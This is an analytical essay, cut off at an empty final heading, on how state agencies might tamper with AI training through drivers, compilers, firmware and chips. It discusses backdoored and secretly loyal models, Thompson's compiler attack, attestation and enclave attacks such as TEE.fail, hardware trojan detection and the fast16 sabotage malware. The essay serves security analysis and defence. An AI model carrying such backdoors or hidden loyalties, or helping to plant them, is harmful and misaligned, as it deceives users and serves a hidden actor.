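# Government access to AI training infrastructure: could intelligence agencies compromise models through hardware and drivers?

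## What a training run depends on and what tampering with it means

Companies that build large AI models train them mostly on equipment and software from other companies. One firm designs the processors and writes the software that controls them, another manufactures them, and a cloud provider often owns the machines and the building. A government that wanted to change what a model does could therefore try to bypass the developer by having an intelligence agency alter equipment or software that the developer had bought or rented. How training happens in practice affects whether that would work, whether an agency would want to do it, and whether anyone would notice.

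The training stack is everything a training run depends on, from chips and firmware through drivers, compilers and cloud software up to the developer's own code and data. The lower layers are the parts of the stack beneath the developer's code, which that code needs in order to run. A driver is privileged software that an operating system uses to control a device such as a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. Firmware is software that runs on the device itself, before and beneath the operating system.

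*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that companies use in production and finds 4,664 direct dependencies. Following the dependencies of those dependencies led to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The count includes software for running finished models as well as training them, and it starts only from open-source projects, so it gives a sense of scale but doesn't list what any one company's cluster contains.

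### One training step

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in a loop. At the start of each pass, software on ordinary processors fetches a batch of examples and turns the text into numerical tokens. The developer writes or chooses this software and can generally read it. The data is harder to vouch for because much of it was written by strangers on the public web. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing a routing rule or retry policy in the collection software can also shift the mix of data in a training set, even when the sources and the training code are unchanged.

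The researchers' description of the model then has to become instructions a GPU can execute. They write it in a framework such as Google's JAX or PyTorch, which Meta and several other frontier developers use, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Both frameworks are open source, so a developer can read and patch them and choose which version to run. The developer usually packs the framework and its libraries into a container image, a bundle of software that every machine in the cluster runs. Many of these images build on one that NVIDIA publishes, and developers get NVIDIA's patches to it when they rebuild their own images on top of it.

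Developers see less of what happens below the framework. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes two stages of compilation. A compiler first turns the source code into PTX, an assembly language for an idealised GPU. A second program, ptxas, then turns the PTX into binary code for a particular generation of chip. A compiler inside the GPU driver can also do this second stage when the program runs. Two developers with identical source code and PTX may therefore run different machine code because their drivers differ. Triton, OpenAI's language for writing GPU routines, also produces PTX, so code written in it goes through the same final stage.

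That final stage is closed. *PTXAS v13.0*, an outsider's attempt to document the program, describes ptxas as a fully proprietary 37.7-megabyte binary and is based entirely on reverse engineering it. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), which covers both the CUDA toolkit (NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs) and the driver, prohibits customers from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling any portion of the software. A narrower restriction on the compiler's output concerns translating it for other makers' hardware. A developer therefore seems free to examine its own compiled routines for signs of tampering, but not the compiler that made them.

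The driver then hands the compiled routines to the GPU. Part of the driver runs inside the operating system's kernel, with the highest privileges on the machine, and NVIDIA publishes the source code for that part with every release. Its Blackwell chips and their successors work only with these open kernel modules, which developers can compile themselves. The rest of the driver runs outside the kernel and is the same whichever kernel modules a customer installs. When NVIDIA opened the kernel modules in 2022, it wrote that the rest of the driver, including CUDA, would remain closed source and ship as prebuilt binaries.

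The open modules in turn need firmware. Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small processor, the GPU System Processor, which handles start-up and management tasks that the main machine used to perform. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA's explanation that its driver is split in two, with one portion on the host CPU and the other on this processor. The second portion arrives as binary files, so a developer who reads all the kernel modules' code still doesn't know what the firmware does. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* describes a setting that turns the firmware off, but the open kernel modules depend on the processor, so the owner of a Blackwell chip appears to be unable to use that setting.

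NVIDIA writes the updates to all of this, and whoever operates the cluster decides when to install them. NVIDIA's standard contract lets it change the form and content of the software without notice, disclaims any warranty against hidden defects and caps its total liability at ten dollars. The contract gives a developer no right to look inside the software and almost no remedy if something is wrong with it. Such terms are common in commercial software, and a company that buys tens of thousands of chips may well negotiate better ones in private. A developer that rents its machines also relies on the cloud provider, which updates its virtual machine, storage and networking software on its own schedule.

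Even a legitimate update can affect a model. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a driver release can alter how training converges if it changes how the GPU carries out floating-point arithmetic. A lower layer can therefore influence the result of training, though steering training towards a chosen result is much harder.

The chips then do the arithmetic, most of which is matrix multiplication. If X holds the inputs to one layer of the model and W holds its weights, the chip computes XW and passes the result to the next layer. At the end, it compares the model's prediction with the actual text to calculate the error, called the loss. The chip then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. NVIDIA designs most of the accelerators in use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. AMD, Google, Amazon,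 Intel and Huawei have competing designs. Nobody can update a circuit after manufacture, although new firmware can change how the chip uses it. A developer can test whether a chip gives correct answers, but has no practical way to check billions of transistors against a design it has never seen. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) draws on earlier academic work to list malicious circuits in GPUs or Google's TPUs as a possible way to corrupt a model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

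No single chip can train a large model, so thousands of them share the batch. In the simplest arrangement each of N chips holds a copy of the weights and computes a gradient from its own examples, and the chips then average their results:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

A communication library, on NVIDIA systems usually NCCL, carries out the exchange over network adapters and switches that have firmware of their own. NVIDIA publishes NCCL's source code. Because every copy of the model receives the same average, a wrong gradient from one chip reaches all of them, diluted by a factor of N. The framework then updates the weights:

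new weights = old weights − η × g

η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. (Real runs use more complex rules that also keep running averages of past gradients.) The developer can read the code for this update, but the chip does the arithmetic.

The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point. The developer can keep it, test it and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals any later change to the file. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that the hash authenticates the file but gives no information about the process that produced it. If something interfered with the arithmetic before the save, the hash is computed from the altered weights and will still match them. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must all be sound for a security claim to hold. For the claim that nobody interfered with a training run,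 that set includes nearly the whole stack.

### Kinds of tampering

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these three properties to AI. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, planting a hidden behaviour in the model breaches integrity, and knocking a data centre offline breaches availability. A model has integrity, in the sense used here, if nobody has changed its weights, training data or infrastructure secretly or without authority. A change made without the developer's knowledge would therefore breach integrity even if a court or a minister had authorised it, because it was secret.

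Integrity attacks are either model sabotage or model subversion, depending on their purpose. Sabotage makes a model worse or its training slower, for example by altering a maths library so that every run needs a third more computing time. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, for example by making a coding assistant write exploitable bugs into government contractors' software. While a saboteur only has to do damage, a subverter has to add a specific behaviour and keep the model good enough that people continue to use it.

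A subverted model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In an essay on the same subject, Banerjee imagines a model that writes insecure code whenever it reads the text "var_47" and behaves normally otherwise. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed, deliberately instilled disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of a model loyal to Kim Jong Un that is helpful on 99% of queries but nudges conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions towards Pyongyang's framing.

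Backdoors and secret loyalties overlap, and writers draw the line between them in different places. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without needing a trigger, and add that the same method of attack could produce either result, depending on how capable the model is. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secret loyalty by whose interests the model advances and by the fact that users, operators and auditors have not been told. It seems cleanest to use "backdoor" to describe when the behaviour appears and "secret loyalty" to describe whom it benefits. A password that removes a model's safety limits for anyone who types it is then only a backdoor. A model that looks for a chance to help one government in every conversation has a secret loyalty but no backdoor, while one that plants a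 flaw for an agency whenever it sees that agency's code phrase has both.

### A chip with a remote switch

If someone outside the data centre could switch off its chips, this would seem to threaten only availability. The training run would stop, but the last checkpoint would be intact, and the developer could resume on other hardware with the same model as before.

That answer could change depending on whether the developer knows about the switch and what else can be sent through the same channel. Integrity covers infrastructure as well as weights, so a switch that an agency added in secret is a breach even if nobody ever uses it. A switch that the manufacturer documents, or that a law openly requires, is not a breach by itself. A circuit that accepts only an "off" command can do nothing but stop the chip. But if the command arrives through firmware that also accepts new code from outside,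 whoever controls the switch may also be able to change the chip's calculations, which would threaten integrity as well as availability.

Selective use of the remote switch is harder to classify. An agency that disabled a few chips each week, in a way that looked like ordinary hardware failure, would slow the developer down but leave every weight correct. That counts as sabotage by the definition above, though it harms availability rather than integrity. The remote switch therefore threatens availability in every version, but it threatens integrity only if it is secret or if its control path can do more than switch chips off.

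### Whose government

A foreign intelligence agency generally has to break into AI training infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne list its means as network intrusion, recruiting insiders, compromising suppliers and social engineering. They see its main constraint as the risk of getting caught, which might lead to diplomatic damage and retaliation. Its motives include weakening a rival's AI industry and gaining a military advantage, so it could be interested in both sabotage and subversion.

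A developer's own government can do all of this, and can also ask, pay or compel the developer to cooperate. It has less reason to sabotage the company, because it usually regards the company's success as a national asset. It may still have reason to subvert a model, since officials could want influence over one that their own citizens or other governments rely on. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists senior officials of the United States and allied governments among the actors who might misuse a secretly loyal model, alongside those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

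The division is not always clear, because the developer and its suppliers may be in different countries. A French company that trains on NVIDIA chips in an American cloud is foreign to the US government, but its suppliers are subject to American law. A government's legal access depends on where the supplier is, while its motive depends more on where the developer is and who uses the model.

### The argument

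The worry about intelligence agencies and the lower layers rests on four premises:

1. An agency can get into a lower layer of the training stack.
2. From there it can change a model in a way that is useful to it, by spoiling the model or by making it serve the agency.
3. Nobody would notice the change, at least until it had done its work.
4. This route would serve the agency better than the others open to it, such as recruiting an employee or planting poisoned text in the training data.

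If all four premises are true of the same operation, a capable agency has both the means and a reason to compromise models through hardware and drivers. It isn't enough, for example, that a driver is easy to get into if it permits only crude damage, and that a chip could be altered precisely if no agency could get the alteration into the factory. Whether the premises hold may also depend on whether the aim is sabotage or subversion, and on whether the agency belongs to the developer's own government or a foreign one. If only the fourth premise fails, an agency could still use this route when the ones it prefers are closed.

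Little of the existing work on model integrity examines attacks through training infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoned training data as the primary route of attack. Their report excludes bugs planted in training infrastructure to slow AI development, although they consider such attacks "quite plausible".

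## Why no layer can vouch for the layers beneath it

A developer who suspects that someone has altered a GPU driver might compare the driver file's hash with that of a trusted copy. A match doesn't prove that the machine is running the original driver, because the hashing program reads the file through the operating system. An attacker who controls the operating system's kernel can make it return the original file while the machine runs the altered one.

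The same problem affects any test that runs on the machine it is testing:

1. A program learns about its machine only from the results that lower layers return to it.
2. Someone who controls a lower layer can change those results.
3. A test for tampering is a program, and it depends on the same layers as everything else on the machine.
4. A test on a compromised machine can therefore return whatever result the attacker has prepared.

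Testing the kernel as well doesn't help much, because that test depends on the firmware, and a test of the firmware depends on the chip. Each test needs another test of the layer beneath it.

The argument has limits, though. An attacker has to recognise a test in order to falsify its result, and may not have prepared for one that the developer wrote this morning. It also covers only programs on the suspect machine. A developer can take out the disk and read it on another computer, provided that the attacker hasn't reached that computer too. (fast16, a sabotage program that falsified engineering calculations, could spread to neighbouring machines.)

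### Thompson's compiler

The best-known version of the argument comes from Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described how to put a backdoor into a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code.

He started with the old programming exercise of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can contain any amount of extra material and will copy that too.

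He then showed how a compiler can retain something that its source no longer contains. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose its programmers want it to accept "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognize the symbol, so they first write the number 11 into the source, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 with "\v", because the installed compiler translates "\v" to 11. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the binary that compiled it.

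The attack combines these two ideas. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and miscompiled it to accept a password he knew as well as the user's real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler itself and inserted both pieces into it. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both pieces from the source. From then on, clean source code produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program.

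Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who run code they can't trust. His example was a compiler, but he wrote that an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor) would have worked too, and that such bugs are harder to detect at lower levels. In AI training, NVIDIA's ptxas plays much the same role as his compiler. A developer could read every line of its own code and of PyTorch and still miss something that ptxas had inserted.

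Accounts differ on what happened when Thompson tried the attack at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2009) writes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that it succeeded against another group there, which never detected it. According to thaliaarchi's *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes that draws on later online comments, someone in another department noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. A small mistake in how the backdoor handled a piece of text caused the growth. If the notes are right, the attack was discovered through the file's size, and the source code contained no trace of it.

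### Checking one compiler with another

David A. Wheeler's dissertation develops a reply that the programmer Henry Spencer had sketched in a short posting in 1998. The method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second and unrelated compiler to test the first. Suppose a developer has a compiler binary A and the source code s that supposedly produced it. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the test works as follows:

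1. Compile s with the unrelated compiler T. Call the result B₁.
2. Compile s again, this time with B₁. Call the result B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

B₁ will usually differ from A, because T and A generate machine code in different ways. But both should behave as s specifies, so they should produce the same output when they compile the same program. If A is clean, B₂ and A are identical. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T doesn't, B₁ and B₂ won't contain it either, so B₂ won't match A.

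Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions. He also ran it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The most important assumption is independence, meaning that neither T nor the machine it runs on contains a backdoor that would affect this test in the same way. T may be slow, or even malicious in other respects. Because an attacker wouldn't know which compiler the defender would choose, they would have to corrupt every likely candidate with matching changes to pass the test. Wheeler points out that this gives the defender an advantage that is unusual in computer security.

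A match shows only that a binary corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read the source and recognise anything malicious in it. The test also needs the source, so only NVIDIA or an auditor it gives access to could apply it to ptxas. Compiling on a different processor provides an independent check on the hardware, as T does on the software. The equivalent for a whole model would be to repeat a training run on another maker's chips, although the results would rarely match bit for bit.

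### Moving trust to a vendor's key

Chip makers instead build in a bottom layer that software can't change. In secure boot, a small program fixed in the silicon starts first. It uses the manufacturer's public key to check the firmware's digital signature, and it runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware checks the next piece of software the same way, and so on. An outsider without the signing key can't get altered firmware to start.

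Attestation is a signed statement by a device about which hardware and software it is running. Each component records a hash of the next one before starting it, and the device signs the list of hashes with a private key that the manufacturer put into the chip. The developer uses a different computer to verify the signature and compare the hashes with the expected ones. A compromised kernel can't forge the statement because it doesn't have the key. Attestation therefore answers the argument about self-testing for the layers above the chip's root.

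Confidential computing combines attestation with isolation. The processor runs a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, which other software on the machine isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that the technique separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. For a developer that rents machines, it removes the cloud provider's administrators and the hypervisor, which divides a server among customers, from the trusted computing base, but the chip vendor remains in it.

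Confidential computing reached AI chips only recently. NVIDIA's H100, which shipped with the feature in July 2023, was the first GPU to have it, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The H100 generation doesn't support it for large-scale training and protects GPU memory with access controls, not encryption. The Blackwell generation begins to address the training gap and encrypts traffic between GPUs. As far as public documentation shows, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have no on-chip equivalent. A developer that trains on several makers' chips, as Anthropic does, therefore can't yet rely on confidential computing across all its hardware.

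Attestation can't protect a developer from the vendor at its root. A signature shows who signed the firmware, but not what the firmware does. If an agency stole NVIDIA's signing key, or compelled NVIDIA to use it, malicious firmware would start normally. The attestation would be accurate, since it would give the correct hash of firmware that NVIDIA had signed. Customers could still compare hashes with one another, and a version built for a single victim would stand out. To avoid this, the agency would have to put its code into the release that everyone receives, or corrupt the root of trust in the silicon so that the chip signs a false list of hashes.

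A vendor's mistake can have a similar effect without anyone's cooperation. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used a weak hash function when checking microcode signatures. An attacker could use this weakness to load malicious microcode underneath AMD's confidential computing. Thompson wrote in 1984 that a bug in microcode would be almost impossible to find.

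Cloud providers also supply firmware for the virtual machines they rent out. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google signs the hashes of this firmware, so customers can confirm that they have the version Google intended. But Google doesn't publish the source, and outsiders can't rebuild the binary to check it. The host machine also passes configuration tables to the virtual machine at start-up. These tables can carry code that reads and writes protected memory, and Google doesn't sign reference values for them. The engineer argues that Google could insert a backdoor through either the firmware or the tables.

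In the same post, the engineer considers what happens if a government compels the companies involved. A cloud operator controls the firmware updates and the traffic in and out of the enclave. The engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for the processors they sell, but admits this is speculative. A government that got both the cloud operator and the chipmaker to cooperate could defeat the protection entirely. The legal instrument the engineer has in mind, the US national security letter, is a demand for records and may well not extend to signing keys. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who says the technology is meant to make compelled disclosure too expensive, and that one whistleblower could destroy a cloud provider's business. That gives companies a reason to resist, but it depends on someone inside finding out and being willing to talk.

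### The memory attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on secure enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three place a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard. The first two work only on DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers.

The attacks exploit a trade-off in how server processors encrypt their memory. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025, traces all three to deterministic encryption, which turns the same data into the same ciphertext every time. Someone who watches the memory traffic can learn to recognise particular values without breaking the cipher. Intel used a stronger method in earlier products for personal computers, but switched to deterministic encryption so that it could protect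 up to a terabyte of memory.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, where earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The researchers used it to extract a secret key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key they could sign attestations for software running with no protection, and Intel's checks accepted them. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking into the GPU. A customer could therefore see a valid statement about a protected GPU while the work ran on an unprotected one.

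The TEE.Fail attack requires control of the server's operating system and a few minutes of physical access. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. The attack doesn't by itself change the arithmetic of a training run, but it means a developer can no longer treat a valid attestation as proof of a remote machine's state without also knowing who has had access to that machine.

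Neither processor maker promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the company issued updates in December 2025 against a different physical attack that also fell outside its threat model.

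Schneier objects that physical access is what enclaves are supposed to guard against. A reader of his blog, Rob Stubbs, replied that enclaves mainly protect against malicious software on the same system and prove which code is running, and that resisting every physical attack would take the anti-tamper mechanisms of specialised security modules. That level of protection may be enough for a company that guards the building its servers are in. It is less reassuring against an intelligence agency, which might intercept a server in transit or get help from someone who works in the data centre.

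The weakness was still there in 2026. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors, and the researchers expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some users of enclaves have responded by checking where a machine is, or by accepting only specific processors they know are in secure buildings. Intel has also published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that a given processor is in its custody, though the tools for it had not shipped when the Ritual engineer wrote about it. Such measures would help against an outsider with portable attack equipment, but they require trusting the operator. For AI chips more generally, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper resistance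 against attackers up to the level of states among the open challenges.

### Looking at the chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits made during design or manufacture. If software can't show whether a chip contains one, perhaps inspection under a microscope can. An image of the circuits doesn't depend on what the chip reports about itself, so physical inspection seems to avoid the regress.

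In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2022), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether trojans could be detected by comparing chips with their digital layouts. They used four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. To simulate trojans, a red team made small changes to the layouts so that they no longer matched the manufactured chips. A blue team photographed the chips with a scanning electron microscope and used software to look for every difference. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggests in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that purpose-built microscopes, cleaner rooms and machine learning would improve the result.

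The result is encouraging for chips of that age, but AI accelerators now come from processes several generations finer, and the misses occurred at the smallest feature sizes tested. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) uses the same published images to show a weakness in the method. An attacker could replace a standard cell, one of the small ready-made blocks that make up a chip, with a different cell that looks almost the same. The paper concludes that this is an immediate risk for anyone who relies on such images. Other forms of microscopy can reveal differences in how manufacturers have treated the silicon, but the paper expects good images of that kind across a whole chip to be costly and difficult. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that high-quality imaging of one fine layer costs 16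 times as much as imaging a metal layer, which limits it to a small number of chips.

An inspector also needs to know what the chip should look like. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is benign and that the danger comes from manufacture and transport. If someone at the design company had put the trojan into the layout, the image and the layout would match. A developer that buys GPUs doesn't normally have the layout. Wheeler notes that even chip designers often can't see the final version, because manufacturers and suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks keep parts of it secret.

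Then there is the rest of the shipment. This kind of imaging generally destroys the chip, so the developer learns about chips it can no longer use. What it can infer about the others depends on how the attacker worked. Manufacturers print each layer of a chip through a mask, a kind of stencil. If the attacker altered the masks, every chip made with them has the change, and one good sample might reveal it. If the attacker altered individual chips or swapped them in transit, one clean chip shows very little. Suppose that k chips out of N are bad, and the developer images n of them at random. The chance of catching at least one is roughly

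P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If 10 of 10,000 chips are bad, imaging 20 gives about a 2% chance of finding a bad one, even if imaging never misses a bad chip. To reach 95%, the developer would have to image about 2,600 chips, destroying them in the process. A few bad chips could still matter, because gradient averaging spreads their errors to the whole run.

Tests that leave the chip intact are less sensitive. One method measures signals such as power consumption and compares them with those of a chip known to be good. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* reports that this typically finds trojans no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, a trojan with fewer than about 8 million transistors would probably go undetected. Designers can also build detection circuits into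 the chip, but whoever alters the chip during manufacture can alter those circuits too, so they would also need to be checked.

### Does the argument prove too much?

If taken at face value, the regress would undermine trust in every computer. Banks, hospitals and the intelligence agencies themselves run on hardware they can't fully inspect, and most of their calculations seem to come out right. So the argument may show only that an undetectable attack is conceivable, and it leaves out the practical problems a real attacker faces.

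An attack from a lower layer can fail because the software above it keeps changing. Thompson's backdoor worked because it recognised the login program and the compiler. If someone rewrites those programs, the backdoor may fail to act, or may act at the wrong moment and reveal itself. Wheeler calls this fragility, but warns defenders not to take too much comfort from it. An attacker can use several narrow triggers so that some keep working, and can return later to replace those that stop. Programmers who run into a malfunctioning backdoor may also mistake it for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

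Fragility probably matters more in AI training than it did for Unix, because developers often rewrite their training code and change the structure of their models between generations. An agency would have to alter a chip's circuits long before anyone had written the code for the model it hoped to affect. Firmware and drivers are easier to revise, but a vendor update can remove the attacker's changes unless the attacker also has access to the vendor.

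Thompson says an attack gets harder to detect as it moves down the machine, but Wheeler, discussing hardware that corrupts the manufacture of other hardware, says useful triggers also get harder to build at lower levels, because the attacker has less to recognise. A circuit that multiplies numbers has no obvious way to distinguish those of a language model from those of a weather forecast. This is a bigger obstacle to subversion than to sabotage, since a saboteur may not need to know what the numbers mean.

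The attacker also has to deal with observers outside the machine. A compromised server can't falsify the records of a separate device that monitors its network traffic, and its owner can run the same calculation elsewhere. The Ritual engineer observes that each additional independent operator helps protect integrity, because one uncompromised machine is enough to expose a different answer. But each operator that holds a model's weights also gives thieves another place to steal them. A developer worried about theft therefore has a reason to avoid using several operators, even though this is one of the better defences against tampering.

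The value of a clean test result depends on whether the attacker has prepared for the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a cluster is compromised, and runs a test that an honest cluster always passes. If the attacker has prepared for that test, a compromised cluster always passes too, and the probability stays at 5%. If the attacker hasn't, and the test would catch tampering nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the probability to about 0.5%. A standard diagnostic tool that the vendor ships to every customer is probably closer to the first case, because an agency could study it in advance. It is much harder to prepare for a test that the developer has kept secret and whose results it checks on unrelated hardware.

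## What intelligence agencies have secretly done to hardware, drivers and calculations

Intelligence agencies have altered drivers, firmware, software updates and finished devices, mostly to spy on the people who used them. The closest known precedent for tampering with a training run is fast16, a sabotage program from around 2005 that used a driver to change the results of arithmetic inside other companies' software.

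### How fast16 worked

The first public description of the program was *fast16* (2026), published in April by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. One part of the program, the carrier, installs itself on a Windows computer and copies itself to others on the same network. It can also install a driver, fast16.sys, which starts with the operating system and sits between Windows and the files it reads. Timestamps date the driver to July 2005 and the carrier to August.

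When Windows opened a program built with Intel's compiler, the driver compared the program's instructions with a list of 101 patterns. If it found a match, it changed the instructions as they loaded into memory. The file on disk stayed the same, so an engineer who reinstalled the same version from a clean copy would probably have got the same wrong answers.

Most of the patterns redirected the program or controlled what it did next, but one block of added code did arithmetic. Reversemode's independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), describes how it worked. The routine followed a simulation until it reached a certain stage, then set two thresholds. It left values below the lower threshold unchanged and applied a preset reduction to those above the upper one. The reduction increased linearly for values between the two. Reversemode could read the numbers in the routine's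 settings but couldn't tell which physical quantity they represented.

Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May, identified the quantity as density. It also confirmed two of the targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which are commercial programs for simulating car crashes, explosions and similar events. In LS-DYNA, fast16 acted only if the user had chosen one of three mathematical models of high explosives, and only after a certain quantity in the simulation had reached five times its starting value. It then reduced the calculated stresses in any material denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre, on a slope that would leave 1% of the true value at a density of 60. If ρ is the density, the program multiplied the true stress by roughly

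m = 1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30

At a density of 31 the user would see about 97% of the true stress, and at 33 about 90%. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion device. The settings that Reversemode extracted contain the number 19, along with 48 and 60, which are both among the densities Symantec lists. The two analyses therefore seem to support each other.

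SentinelLABS notes that an engineer who doubted a result could have exposed the sabotage by running the simulation again on another computer, and that the carrier reduced this risk by installing the driver on neighbouring machines too. The carrier spread through shared folders with weak or default administrator passwords. It did not install itself if it found any of 18 security products. Symantec found that it copied itself only to local addresses, which would have kept it inside the victim's network.

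### What the victims saw

Accounts differ on how the tampering would have looked to its victims. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, says the false data made the pressure in the uranium core appear too low for a nuclear explosion, even when the design worked. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told her that errors of 1 to 5% would probably not have looked unusual to the engineers. He thinks they would have wasted time and resources on a problem that didn't exist.

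Symantec is less sure that fast16 made good designs look like failures. In its own test, the tampered simulation showed the material compressing more than it really would, which doesn't fit easily with that explanation. The company leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or results that made no sense. It adds that an expert might have noticed something wrong, because fast16 altered some outputs without adjusting others that depended on them.

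There is some indirect evidence that the engineers noticed the errors. The 101 patterns fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation software. If the groups appear in the order in which the attackers added them, support for one older build came after support for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers went back to an earlier version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then added support for that version. If so, the engineers saw the errors but blamed the software. Zero Day raises the possibility that the attackers were receiving intelligence each time the engineers changed versions.

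The attackers had to know which programs and builds their targets used, keep that knowledge up to date, and understand the physics well. An agency that wanted to alter a training run in a similar way would need comparable knowledge of the developer's software.

### Who made fast16, and for use against whom

Nothing in fast16's published code identifies its makers. The best clue is a list of driver names among the US National Security Agency (NSA) tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The list included instructions for NSA operators who found another implant on a computer they had broken into. For fast16, the instruction was that there was nothing to see and they should carry on. This would make sense if the NSA or an ally had made fast16 and didn't want anyone to disturb it.

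SentinelLABS's report calls the program state-grade but doesn't name a state. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as probably American, and SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that SentinelOne found evidence of possible US development. Zero Day says the maker was likely the US, Israel or another ally. These attributions all seem to rely mainly on the leaked list, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

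The case for a nuclear target is stronger. Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, an extract from the Institute's analysis, notes that the simulated material is far denser than the metals that commercial users of these programs usually study. Gold, tungsten and plutonium are about as dense as uranium before compression, but few people outside weapons research would have reason to simulate explosives compressing any of them this far. Albright names Iran as the target because of the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. Both software programs were in use there at the time. He says he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

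The first guesses about the target were partly wrong. SentinelLABS matched the patterns against old software and proposed three candidates: LS-DYNA, a Chinese structural engineering package and a Portuguese model of water flow. Symantec confirmed only LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a reply from the Chinese security company Antiy, treats all three original candidates as deliberate targets and infers a plan, which now looks unlikely, to undermine a country's buildings and water management as well as its nuclear work.

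Antiy praises the technical research but considers the timing of its release to be psychological warfare. It also objects to the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet, the better-known program that damaged Iranian centrifuges. This objection seems right, because the two projects overlapped. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet's makers registered internet domains for it in November 2005 and got it into Iran in 2007.

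The date of fast16's first use is still unknown. Its place on the NSA list suggests that operators expected to find it on real machines. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, in October 2017, and antivirus products still barely detected it in 2026.

### Stolen and forged signatures

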